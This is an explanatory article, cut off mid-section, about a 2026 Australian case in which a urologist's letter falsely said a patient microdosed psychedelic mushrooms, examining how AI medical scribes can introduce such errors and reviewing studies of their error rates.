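# A false record of psychedelic mushroom use after an AI-documented urology visit (2026)

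## What happened to Rebecca Green?

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that Rebecca Green had agreed to let an AI system document her first appointment with a urologist, a specialist in the kidneys and urinary tract. She later read in a medical letter that she was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms, which means taking them in amounts too small to cause a trip. Green says she has never taken psychedelic mushrooms. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter, but she could not work out how the claim had got into it.

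The Israeli news site ynet brought the story to readers outside Australia on 18 August with *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026), which credited Green's words to ABC. The case concerns one patient and one letter, but it is of wider interest because a growing number of doctors now use the software in ordinary consultations.

### What an AI scribe is, and who uses one

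An AI scribe is software that drafts a clinical note or letter from the conversation in a medical consultation. A microphone on a phone, tablet or computer captures the sound, speech-recognition software converts it into a word-for-word transcript, and a large language model (an AI model trained to produce text) turns the transcript into a structured document. This description follows *Off the Record*, a July 2026 discussion paper from the Australian campaign group Digital Rights Watch. It agrees with *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes*, a fact sheet from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, the professional body for the country's family doctors.

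The finished document can be a visit summary, a referral letter, a discharge letter or a note that goes straight into the patient's record. The doctor has to read and correct the draft before sending or filing it. The RACGP tells its members to do this clinician review every time because scribes make mistakes.

In a 2024 survey by Avant, an Australian insurer of doctors, 88% of respondents gave saving time as a main reason for using an AI scribe, and 72% gave focusing more on the patient. Gefen cites an American study of 263 physicians and other health professionals in which reported burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no control group and relied heavily on self-reports, so it is weak evidence that the software caused the drop. Measured time savings look smaller. Digital Rights Watch cites a study that followed five American hospitals for more than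 two years and found that clinicians spent about 10% less time on documentation.

Surveys differ on how common AI scribes are. The most widely circulated figures come from newsGP, the RACGP's news site. In *GPs' AI scribe use doubles in one year*, Wisbey (2025) reported that 22% of respondents to a newsGP poll were using AI scribes in August 2024 and 40% in November 2025. Gefen gives the same two numbers as the share who used one "regularly", which is stronger than the poll's wording. According to *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?*, a May 2026 article in the Australian medical news outlet The Medical Republic, the poll asked respondents whether they were currently using scribes "in your general practice". A GP who doesn't use a scribe but works with a colleague who does could truthfully answer yes.

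The Medical Republic and its survey partner Healthed asked 1,535 GPs a narrower question, whether they use an AI scribe for consulting, and only 18.7% said they did. This is the better measure of personal use, and it puts the share closer to one in five than to two in five. Use has grown quickly by either measure, since the same outlet's October 2024 survey put the figure at roughly 8%. More than half of the GPs who use a scribe turn it on in at least 60% of their consultations.

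Writers repeating the 40% figure have applied it to broader groups than the newsGP poll covered. Howden (2026), in *AI tools for doctors*, applies it to Australian GPs in general, although the poll covered only those who chose to answer. Cullen (2026), in *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?*, reports it as more than 40% of Australian doctors, although the poll asked only about general practice.

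Green's doctor was a specialist, and the GP surveys don't cover specialists. Prictor (2026), in *We need to regulate the ‘Wild West’ of medical AI scribes*, notes that specialists and hospitals also use scribes, for tasks including letters and discharge summaries. The closest figure is from Avant's 2024 survey, in which 64% of surgeons and 48% of GPs were using a scribe or likely to start. That survey is two years old, and these percentages combine current users with likely ones. The number of Australian urologists who use an AI scribe is unknown.

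### From the first appointment to the apology

Cullen observes that visits to a new doctor or specialist now often begin with the question "Do you mind if I use AI?" When Green arrived for her first appointment with the urologist, she was asked whether an AI system could document the conversation. She agreed without hesitation because, Gefen reports, she did not want to appear difficult or take up more of the doctor's time.

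So she agreed out of politeness, whatever she thought of the software. Other patients have described something similar, and some had less choice than she did. A community worker who took part in the research for *Off the Record* told Digital Rights Watch that patients "don't really have a choice", given the balance of power between them and the doctor. *Off the Record* also describes a Melbourne psychiatrist who turned away new patients unless they accepted an AI scribe, and a clinic whose online form would not complete a booking without consent. Nothing in Green's account suggests that her urologist would have refused to see her if she had declined.

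In March, Green had surgery for kidney stones. Afterwards, she read a letter that the urologist had sent to her family doctor. It included a false claim that she was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms and a suggestion that this could explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. The suggestion made the error worse, because another doctor might recognize a stray wrong word as a slip but would be less likely to do so when it was presented as a possible cause of a medical problem.

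Green told ABC that she was "gobsmacked and in tears" and said, "I have never done mushrooms in my life." She was receiving compensation for a workplace injury at the time and feared that a mention of illegal drugs in an official document could affect her case. She also described the experience as impersonal. She was injured and needed care, but felt like a stranger to her own doctor, who she thought had not fully understood what was wrong with her.

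Green complained, and the urologist sent an apology and corrected the correspondence. In her reply, the urologist stressed that accurate records mattered to her. She said she had been unable to establish where the mention of mushrooms came from, but she thought it looked like a dictation or transcription mistake. She also promised to review how her clinic used AI. When ABC later asked what had changed at the clinic, she did not answer, so it is not known whether the review took place or changed anything.

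Green felt lucky to have spotted the error and worried about patients who would miss one that could affect their health, job or insurance. She thought someone who read the letter properly before it went out could have caught the error. "I love AI, but the essential ingredient is the human," she told ABC. In her view, the main problem was that people had played too small a part.

March is the only month the press accounts give for any of these events, and they omit the year, presumably 2026. They give no date for the first appointment, the letter, or the day Green read it. She must have found the error between the operation and ABC's report in mid-August, a period of about five months. It is impossible to tell how long the false claim stayed in her family doctor's files before anyone corrected it.

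### Where it happened

The appointment took place in Australia. The clearest confirmation is in *ה-AI המציא שהמטופלת השתמשה בסמים* ("The AI invented that the patient used drugs"), a short item that the Israeli outlet Arutz 7 ran in its world-news section on 19 August 2026. Its first sentence places the appointment in Australia, but the item does not name a city or clinic.

Nothing connects Green's care to Israel or to the Israeli health organisation Clalit, but the story is easy to misread as an Israeli one. Gefen also wrote it up in Hebrew, and that version went online about six hours before the English one. *הרופאה נתנה ל-AI לסכם את הביקור* (roughly, "The doctor let AI summarise the visit"; גפן, 2026) names no country in its headline, and its subheading mentions only Israel, as a place where similar tools are under trial. The only expert it quotes is also Israeli, Clalit's head of innovation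 Ran Balicer, who discusses AI error. Australia first comes up in the second paragraph, as the home of the broadcaster Green spoke to. Someone who skimmed the top of the page could reasonably conclude that an Israeli patient had found a false drug record at an Israeli clinic.

### What is documented and what is not

Two ynet articles and an Arutz 7 item all rely on ABC for the facts about Green, so their agreement does not make the account any stronger. The link to ABC in the Arutz 7 item carries a ChatGPT tracking tag, which suggests that whoever prepared the item reached the ABC page through the chatbot. ABC's account is based on what Green said and on the urologist's written reply, which the press reported in part.

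Green and the urologist agree that the letter contained a claim about psychedelic mushrooms and that the claim was wrong. Their agreement is strong evidence, because a doctor has little reason to apologise for a sentence that never appeared in her letter, or to remove one she still believed. The evidence that Green has never used mushrooms is her own word, as it would be for almost anybody, but the urologist evidently accepted it.

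The evidence that AI caused the error is much weaker. The urologist's reply was more guarded than the headlines, which give the impression that an AI scribe definitely made up the mushroom use. She spoke of dictation or transcription, which are different: in dictation, a doctor speaks the text of a letter aloud at the end of the visit or afterward, while a scribe works from the conversation with the patient. Her promise to review the clinic's use of AI shows that she thought the software was a plausible cause, but it does not establish that it was.

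Green consented to the recording at her first appointment, but the letter was sent following the operation, according to Gefen's Hebrew article. The reported chronology does not show whether the letter's text came from the first conversation, a later one, or something the urologist dictated after the surgery. The usual account, in which a patient agrees to the use of AI and the AI then writes that she takes drugs, is a reasonable but unconfirmed interpretation of these events.

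No one has published the material that could settle the matter, namely the name of the product, the audio, the transcript and the full letter. The false sentence is known only in paraphrase, so "microdosing" may be the letter's own term or a journalist's. The audio may well no longer exist. According to the RACGP, most providers of AI scribes do not store it, so neither doctor nor patient can listen to it later. Digital Rights Watch reviewed the data policies of seven providers on the Australian market and found that most, if not all, claim to delete the audio as soon as the software has transcribed it. This protects privacy but removes the best means of checking a disputed sentence. If Green's urologist used a product of this kind, the closest surviving evidence of their conversation would be any transcript the clinic kept.

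## How could the mushrooms have got into the letter?

The false claim could have entered Green's letter at almost any point between the microphone and the family doctor's inbox. The urologist suspected a dictation or transcription error but could not trace the cause. AI scribes make errors like this one, so the software is a likely but unproven source.

### From speech to letter

A microphone first picks up the doctor, the patient, anyone else in the room and any background noise, and the device converts the sound into numbers. Every later step works only from the output of the step before, as Kuhn explains in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (2026), a review of how the technology works, so a shake of the head never enters the system. Distance from the microphone and fairly modest background noise can also make the transcript worse, according to Elsayed's review *Socio-Technical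 Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026).

Speech-recognition software then turns the digital sound into a transcript. It looks for a probable sequence of words, given the sound and the patterns in its training data. When speech is fast, faint or overlapping, several sequences may fit, and the software can choose the wrong one. It can also drop words, which is harmless for an "um" but reverses the meaning if "I don't take them" loses its "don't".

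The software also has to work out who said what. It groups stretches of speech that seem to come from the same voice and labels them as doctor, patient or someone else. If a label is wrong, correctly transcribed words are attributed to the wrong person. Kuhn gives the example of a doctor's question that is recorded as the patient's statement. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) describes how a symptom that the patient reports can also be recorded as the doctor's finding.

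Next, a large language model receives the labelled transcript and formatting instructions, often a template with headings for the history, assessment and plan. It writes the draft a small piece at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. The text reads smoothly, but the likely continuation is not always true. Kuhn warns that a draft may say the patient has a symptom she denied, or fill in a familiar clinical pattern that the conversation did not support.

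The transcript may not be the model's only source. Heidi, a scribe used in Australia, drafts documents from the transcript, a template and anything the user has entered in a "context" tab, according to Heidi Health's *American Psychiatric Association (APA) Question Responses* (2025). If a doctor pasted an old referral letter there, a mistake in it could reappear in the new document. The product Green's urologist used is not known.

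Doctors also reuse finished notes. A specialist might copy the history from a first-visit note into a letter written after an operation. By then, the specialist may no longer remember the conversation well enough to notice that a sentence is wrong. Elsayed points out that errors spread from one visit to the next when clinicians copy earlier text forward.

The last safeguard is clinician review. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care (2025) lists timely review of all AI summaries as one way to manage risks to patients. A clinician who checks a letter in a hurry can miss an error, and a second clinic then has a copy of the error once the letter is sent.

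### An invented example

The following exchange is invented, and nothing suggests that Green and her urologist had a conversation like it. A urologist is looking for the cause of bleeding around a patient's kidney and asks whether she takes anything that might thin her blood. The patient says, "No. My husband takes those mushroom capsules from the health shop, just tiny doses, but I don't touch them." She is reaching for her bag as she speaks, so parts of the answer are faint.

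| Step | Result in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Recording | "My husband" and "but I don't touch them" are barely audible |
| Speech recognition | The transcript reads "No. Takes those mushroom capsules from the health shop, just tiny doses" |
| Telling the speakers apart | The software correctly labels the patient as the speaker, but she now seems to be talking about herself |
| Drafting the history | "She is microdosing psychedelic mushrooms" |
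| Drafting the assessment | "This may explain the earlier bleeding" |
| Reuse | The doctor copies both sentences into a letter after surgery |
| Review and sending | The doctor skims the letter and sends it to the family doctor |

The biggest change happens when the model drafts the history. The patient's husband took a legal supplement, but "mushroom" and "tiny doses" often appear together in writing about psychedelics, so the model writes that the mushrooms were psychedelic. The link to the bleeding doesn't require a separate mistake, because the doctor had asked the question to find a cause and the model treats the apparent answer as a possible cause.

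The real letter reportedly contained the same drug history and suggestion that it could explain bleeding. Speech recognition on its own doesn't normally compose medical explanations, so a language model or the doctor may have made the connection. The doctor may also have dictated a sensible explanation, such as a medicine that affects clotting, and the software got the name of the cause wrong.

### Did the software mishear something?

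A misheard word is the explanation closest to the urologist's own, and mishearing is common. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, tested for this in 12 practice consultations between medical students and actors playing patients. They compared transcripts from NotebookLM, a general-purpose Google tool that isn't a medical scribe, with reference transcripts that two physicians prepared by hand.

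The software got only 3.3% of the words wrong or left them out, but an average consultation of 14 minutes contained 19 errors that changed the meaning of a word or phrase. Medical terms accounted for 42% of these errors. The software made errors in 7.2% of the patients' words, compared with 1.9% of the students'. Missing words were over five times as common as added ones, so leaving out "my husband" would be a more typical error than adding a drug name that nobody said.

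Some errors are easy to spot. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* gives the example of a canine tooth that became a "K9". The paper's main concern is errors such as "upper right canine" becoming "upper left canine", because the sentence still makes sense. The mushroom claim also made sense as a sentence, though it surprised Green.

Still, unless the letter's wording was much vaguer than the press paraphrase, "microdosing psychedelic mushrooms", the speech-recognition software would have had to get several words wrong, rather than just one, and happen to produce a familiar phrase. It is more plausible that the software made a smaller error and a language model then expanded it.

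Speech-recognition software can also produce entire phrases that no one said. This is a form of hallucination, in which an AI's output includes a statement that nothing in its input supports. Researchers had reported the problem in OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper by 2024. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) describes how Whisper can turn silence or background noise into confident, grammatical text, even though its internal activity differs measurably between speech and other sounds.

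Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, looked for where a transcript can become disconnected from the audio. In two speech-recognition models, they bypassed parts of the encoder, the component that converts sound into an internal representation. Skipping the final block changed the output for nearly every utterance, while skipping the middle blocks made little difference. This helps locate where the models tie the text to the sound. It doesn't fully explain why hallucinations happen in ordinary use, and they do not claim that it does.

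The best evidence shows that such hallucinations are often stock phrases, which makes mushrooms an unlikely example. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people listen to 3,611 clips from companies' earnings calls and mark any text from seven speech-recognition models that matched nothing in the audio. Depending on the model, 21.4% to 43.8% of the clips contained such text. Those rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers deliberately chose clips on which the models disagreed. Ten stock phrases per model accounted for an average of 55% of the hallucinations, and the most common included "thank you" and "okay".

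Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, added noise to recordings of 272 simulated consultations and ran them through Whisper and a large language model. One simulated patient complained only of an ache in the right ankle, but the transcript of the noisy recording also contained a question about blood in the stool and the words "I take Metformin", a diabetes medicine. Attributing an invented medicine to the patient is quite close to what happened to Green.

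The same experiment shows why a clinic can't rely on a low count of wrong words. Mild, steady background noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points, but the share of outputs with a high-risk error rose from 13.6% to 27.2%. With other people talking in the background, that share reached 66.9% even at the mildest noise level. Another AI model graded the outputs against a reference that physicians had checked, so the percentages may not be exact. Jiang and colleagues had also instructed the language model to back safety-critical claims with exact quotations from the transcript, but that rule can't catch a false statement already in the transcript.

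### Did someone else's words become Green's history?

A question or passing remark would better explain such specific wording, because somebody would have mentioned mushrooms. Doctors often ask new patients about smoking, alcohol and drugs. If the urologist asked about recreational drugs and gave mushrooms as an example, the AI could have attributed those words to the patient or missed the patient's "no", and then recorded that the patient used mushrooms. A remark about a friend or a news story could have led to the same error.

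Nolan and Burke found errors at 7.3% of the points where the speaker changed or seemed to change, and about five errors per consultation altered the meaning. Jiang and colleagues found that, even without added noise, 19% of their transcripts reversed at least one clinically relevant denial or confirmation.

Clinicians run into such errors in practice. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, about their corrections to AI drafts. In one reported error, the software assigned a spouse's transplant status to the patient. Clinicians also said that drafts could overemphasize a secondary issue and turn a keyword into a separate diagnosis. The interviews can't show how often these mistakes occur, since the researchers mostly recruited frequent users and did not count errors.

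One way to test this explanation is to ask Green and the urologist whether drugs or mushrooms came up. Gefen does not report an answer from either of them. If neither remembers a mention, the explanation becomes weaker, although people forget passing remarks.

### Did the language model fill a gap?

The language model may have invented the claim even though nothing in the conversation suggested it. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations, none involving real patients. AI models found and challenged possible errors in the notes, and clinicians then checked samples of the results. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but a scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy.

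Of the 618 errors that remained after the checks, 93 involved an invented name or sex. Fox and colleagues conclude that the products fill unknowns with made-up specifics instead of flagging them as unknown. They did not count how often the products did flag a gap, so the finding does not show how often the products invent details when information is missing. In a related error, a clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the scribe recorded that the patient had received that advice during the consultation.

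*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a 16-week trial with hospital specialists in outpatient clinics on Australia's Gold Coast in 2024. Of the 43 clinicians who answered a survey, 47% had seen hallucinations, including medications, allergies and smoking status that no one had discussed. The invented smoking status is a close parallel to the mushrooms, because smoking and drug use are often recorded in the same part of a medical history. One medical officer complained that the software "jumped to conclusions that were not my own", which fits the letter's suggestion about bleeding. The survey was small, covered one product, and relied on what clinicians noticed and remembered.

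Psychedelic mushrooms would still be an odd way to fill a blank, because a model that predicts likely text should more often produce something ordinary, such as "no recreational drug use". But odd guesses do happen. In the study by Fox and colleagues, one scribe gave a patient whose name was inaudible the name "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Prictor mentions a scribe that recorded an oral contraceptive for a male patient.

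### Did the text come from elsewhere?

The claim could have been true of somebody else. One clinician interviewed by Guo and colleagues said that a nurse came into the room to discuss another patient's chemotherapy orders, and the discussion ended up in the wrong person's draft. Something similar could happen if a doctor forgot to stop a recording between appointments or pasted text into the wrong file. A mix-up like this would explain why the urologist could not find the claim in Green's records. It would also mean that Green's letter had disclosed another patient's drug use.

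The error might also have come from an earlier document about Green, such as a referral letter or old note, and either the doctor or the software could have copied it. If so, it might still be in that document even though the urologist corrected her own letter. The evidence against both versions is that the letter linked the mushrooms to bleeding around Green's kidney, so someone or something must have connected the copied text to Green's case.

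Dictation is at least as plausible, because the letter followed Green's operation and surgeons often dictate such letters. The urologist might have misspoken or confused two patients, in which case the error was entirely human. Or the dictation software might have garbled a correct sentence. A clinician told Guo and colleagues about dictating something and getting back text of unknown origin.

Some products, such as Heidi, handle both dictation and AI scribing, so when the urologist wrote of a dictation or transcription error, she may have meant an error in her own speech, a separate dictation program or the AI scribe. On the available facts, the most plausible explanations are a garbled dictation, which fits the date of the letter and the urologist's reply, and a misattributed remark, which fits the strangely specific content.

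### The records that could settle it

The audio, the transcript, the first draft and the log of later edits would probably be enough to show where the error arose. The audio would show whether anyone mentioned mushrooms. If no one did but the word is in the transcript, the speech recognition failed. If the transcript doesn't mention mushrooms but the first draft does, the error came from the language model or some other text it received. If the first draft doesn't mention them either, the claim came in later, through editing, copying or dictation. Audio of any dictation after the surgery would matter as much as audio of the consultation.

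The audio is the record least likely to survive. Heidi Health says it discards session audio once the transcript exists, but keeps dictation audio if the user has turned on a playback feature. It keeps transcripts and notes until the user deletes them or sets an automatic deletion date. The Queensland section of the Royal Flying Doctor Service, which is trying out Heidi, deletes transcripts after only 45 days.

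Avant's *AI medical scribes*, a guide for Australian doctors, says that some products store the audio, some store only the transcript and others keep nothing. Many also collect the doctor's edits, which would be useful in a case like Green's. The guide gives retention periods of a few days to several weeks.

American health systems also delete these files fairly quickly. UCSF Health in San Francisco deletes recordings within 30 days. UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days, and Microsoft's Dragon Copilot stores them for up to 90, according to the Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* Even with 90 days of storage, files from a March consultation would have been gone by the end of June, well before ABC reported the case. A doctor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison told the newspaper that patients usually can't get the audio or transcript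 anyway.

Companies have no common standard for how long to keep this material. To balance privacy against the need for later checks, Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026), in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, suggest keeping the audio until the clinician has validated the transcript, or for a short fixed period. The first option would not have helped Green, who found the error only after the letter had gone out. The second would have helped only if she had read the letter before the period ended.

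Doctors and their insurers have a reason to want recordings deleted. ProAssurance, an American liability insurer, warns that a recording could become evidence in a lawsuit and that even a minor mismatch with the note could damage the doctor's defence. It sees little justification for keeping audio once an accurate note is in the record, but this assumes that someone has already confirmed the note's accuracy. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* adds that a complaint or legal inquiry could lead to a request for the transcript, whose status alongside the official medical record remains unsettled.

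## How often do AI scribes get the record wrong?

The general error rate of AI scribes matters for Green's case because a common kind of error needs less explanation than a rare one. Tests of unedited drafts regularly find errors, but the main reported figures range from under 2% to over 95%.

Much of that spread comes from how researchers count errors. An error rate is the share of units, such as sentences, notes or consultations, that contain an error under a stated standard. The same errors will produce a lower rate per sentence than per note, and a reviewer who counts only clear-cut mistakes will report fewer than one who also counts debatable ones.

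### One draft in three

The most detailed recent count comes from an August 2026 test of three commercial scribes by Fox and colleagues, the source of several examples in the previous section. The test used 142 consultations: 57 between British clinicians and actors, 45 simulated American outpatient visits, and 40 that the researchers wrote themselves. In 30 of those 40, they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Two of the scribes worked from audio. The third worked from written transcripts and produced two versions of each note, bringing the total to 565 notes.

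To find errors, one AI model went through every note 12 times, looking for one type of mistake on each of 11 passes and for anything else on the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then read the full note and transcript for each of these and tried to refute it, with instructions to reject it if that was at all defensible. A third model settled disagreements. Of the 5,898 possible errors, 618 survived, about one in ten.

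Of the 565 draft notes, 177 (31.3%) contained at least one verified failure. At that rate, a doctor who signs 20 drafts a day would have about six to correct. Rates for the three products ranged from 21.3% to 42.3%, but Fox and colleagues warn against ranking them, partly because the products received the consultations in different forms. Several passes often caught the same mistake, so the 618 verified failures include duplicates. Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors, although a cruder method of matching duplicates gives 352 to 529.

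Wrong output, where the note misstates something from the conversation, was the largest category, at 33.5% of the 618. Additions, or hallucinated statements, made up 29.3%, and omissions of relevant information from the consultation made up 23.1%. The other 14% was misplaced text and errors that the sorting software could not classify. The mushroom claim would be an addition if nobody mentioned mushrooms, and wrong output if somebody did and the scribe attributed the remark to Green.

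The closest parallels to her case are the invented aspirin allergy and the patient a scribe called "Gemzar". The allergy is more dangerous, because a doctor who believed the note might have withheld aspirin if the patient's chest pain was a heart attack. Another scribe recorded nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps. Two of the products also described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

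A physician who co-wrote the paper reviewed a sample of the errors the panel had kept and upheld 20 of 21. An outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample, so false alarms are probably rare among the 618. But the two clinicians also accepted all 13 of the panel's rejected errors that Fox and colleagues had mixed into their samples. The samples are too small to show whether the panel rejected many real errors or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible mistake.

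The 31.3% figure is for drafts that no clinician had reviewed, so it doesn't measure how many errors would have reached a patient's record. The scribes also had no access to a patient record. In a real clinic, the software can often get the patient's name and sex from the record and already has the date of the visit. When Fox and colleagues excluded invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error fell to 24.8%. Real consultations are longer and messier than the test ones, which could raise the rate again.

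The overall error rate also depended on the mix of consultations. Scribes made verified errors in 43.4% of the notes from the British mock consultations, but in only 13.5% of those from the ten consultations that an author wrote without knowing about the planted details.

Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, so they have a business interest in showing that AI output needs checking. They partly offset this by releasing their prompts and all 618 findings, with the supporting transcript passages. But they did not name the products or release the notes, so outsiders can't check the figures for each product.

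### The same notes under a looser standard

Fox and colleagues also tested how much their result depended on the instructions they had given the reviewers. They had the stricter of the two models re-review 115 of the notes, which had 1,295 possible errors. The evidence and settings were the same, but the new instructions were to accept an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

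The share of possible errors that the model accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. It accepted 902 that it had previously rejected and still accepted every one that it had accepted before.

| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors accepted | Notes with at least one accepted error |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter model, told to refute | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| More lenient model, told to refute | 17.8% | 54.8% |
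| Full panel, told to refute | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter model, told to judge as an informal reviewer would | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The share of these notes that contain an error is therefore about one in four or almost all, depending on the standard used. Neither is the true rate, because there is no independent set of correct answers to check the notes against. The 96.5% figure doesn't show that almost every draft is dangerous, since some of the extra errors are matters of tidiness. For text under the wrong heading, the panel accepted only 4.3% of complaints, while 88.5% were accepted under the looser standard.

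But under the strict standard, the panel also rejected errors that matter for a case like Green's. In one consultation, a clinician speculated about a patient's medicines and the patient gave an ambiguous "yes". Two scribes recorded this as a confirmed list of current medicines. The panel rejected both errors, but the outside clinician judged them genuine and critical. If something similar happened in Green's consultation, a strict audit of the letter might not have counted it as an error.

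Reported accuracy depends on how errors are found and counted. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company whose automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of its AI notes, while unaided clinicians found them in 6.2% of the same notes. Another company cut its reported error rate from 35.2% to 9.1% by treating reasonable clinical inferences as supported by the conversation. A third advertised that its notes captured 90.2% of the relevant information, but counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical.

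In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians reviewed flagged errors and agreed only fairly well on which were genuine. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarisation, gives a range of reported hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. A buyer comparing a scribe advertised with a 2% error rate and one with a 20% rate can't tell which is better without knowing what each company counted as an error.

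### Ontario's test of 20 approved scribes

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) received wide press coverage for its figures on AI scribes. It examined how the Canadian province's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, had approved 20 scribes for doctors to buy. Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The bidders returned the notes their software produced, and medical professionals assessed whether the notes were accurate and complete.

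Nine of the 20 approved products hallucinated. Some added blood tests or a therapy referral that nobody had mentioned. Notes also stated that there were "no masses found" or that the patient had anxiety, when neither had come up. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key mental health details in at least one test, and six did so in both. All 20 made at least one of these kinds of error.

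These percentages are shares of products, not of notes. Each of the 20 products wrote one note for each of two recordings, making 40 notes. If nine products hallucinated at least once, then between nine and 18 notes contained a hallucination, or 22.5% to 45%. The mental health figures can be converted exactly. Eleven products missed details in one note and six missed them in both, so the problem affected 17 of the 20 products (85%) and 23 of the 40 notes (58%).

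Two recordings are too few to estimate how often any product errs in practice. The vendors also produced the notes wherever they liked, with no evaluator watching. They signed a statement that the notes were unedited, and the Auditor General does not accuse any of them of cheating, but a vendor could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. If this arrangement distorted the findings, it probably made the scribes look better than they were.

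The tests are also fairly old. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), they took place before the province recommended the scribes to doctors in 2024, while the purchasing arrangement began in April 2025, according to the audit. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, cautions in a communiqué that the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025 and that the software is changing quickly. Most of the notes in the census by Fox and colleagues date from August 2026, so it is a better guide to current products.

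Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* reports that Stephen Crawford, the Ontario minister responsible for procurement, responded that the hallucinations occurred while officials were reviewing the scribes, not while doctors were using them. The figures are therefore not a count of errors in patients' records. His response is less reassuring about the selection process, because all 20 products were later approved.

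Accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 available points in that process, or 4%, while a domestic presence in Ontario counted for 159, or 30%. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. A vendor could have scored zero for accuracy and still qualified, because the pass mark of 371 applied only to the total.

In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026), a group of doctors who use scribes argue that the press focused too much on hallucinations. They think the main finding is that Supply Ontario relied on what vendors reported about their own products without independently verifying it. The two problems are connected, because a buyer that doesn't measure accuracy carefully has little basis for choosing the scribe that hallucinates least.

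### Missing facts and invented ones

Omissions made up less than a quarter of the verified errors in the census, but they are the most common error in most studies with human reviewers. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (2025), Anderson, Mohan and colleagues played five AI scribes recordings of 14 simulated visits in a quiet room and graded each draft against a list of key facts that clinical experts had drawn up for that visit. On average, the drafts omitted or garbled 26.3% of the facts, and omissions accounted for 76.3% of the errors.

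The products behind that average differed widely. The one free scribe got 46.1% of the facts wrong, compared with 16.7% to 23.3% for the four commercial ones. The scribes also failed on different facts, so all five got the same fact right only 35.8% of the time. An average visit produced three errors that could have caused moderate to severe harm if nobody had corrected them. In one case, two scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy, the opposite error to the invented allergy in the census.

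Hallucinations were relatively infrequent, but they included made-up test results and made-up comments about a patient's memory. Anderson and colleagues also compared transcripts from four of the scribes with professional transcriptions. Only about a fifth of the transcript errors affected the finished note. The language model apparently ignored or corrected many misheard words, so a mishearing in Green's consultation would not necessarily have reached the letter.

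Fox and colleagues list other studies in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. They attribute their own lower figure mainly to their panel, which accepted 24.6% of possible fabrications as errors but only 6.1% of possible omissions. A reviewer can check the transcript for a fact that appears in the note, but must judge whether a missing fact belonged there. The panel also tended to dismiss an omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note, even under the wrong heading.

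Both studies measured omissions as a share of notes, and their results were close. The census found omissions in 15.4% of notes, and a study of 356 AI drafts that physicians evaluated themselves found them in 18%.

The method that Anderson and colleagues used has the opposite weakness. A list of facts that belong in a note works well for finding omissions, but it would not include "does not microdose mushrooms," so a grader who worked only from the list could miss an invented drug habit. Studies in which most errors are omissions may therefore understate how often scribes invent facts.

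Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) tested six primary-care scribes in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*. They found omissions in the output of all six, but rated every product's notes good or excellent. A note can be well organised and useful overall and still lack something important.

AI scribes can make more incorrect entries than omissions. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record simulated medication histories. It got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong (about 2%), with 36 incorrect entries and ten omissions. In one incorrect entry, the scribe recorded a patient's prawn allergy as "nil known". The task was much narrower than writing up a whole consultation, so the low error rate can't be generalised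 to ordinary notes.

There is less evidence from real clinics. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), clinicians at one medical group audited a random selection of their own notes and found hallucinations and omissions infrequent, but a self-audit can count only the errors that the clinician notices. The finding is compatible with the Gold Coast survey, in which 47% of clinicians had seen hallucinations, because a clinician who found one hallucination in 200 notes would belong to that 47% and could still call them infrequent.

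### From sentences to notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reported hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%, which matches the bottom of the published range. The researchers ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, each on 25 primary-care consultations, for 450 notes in all. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

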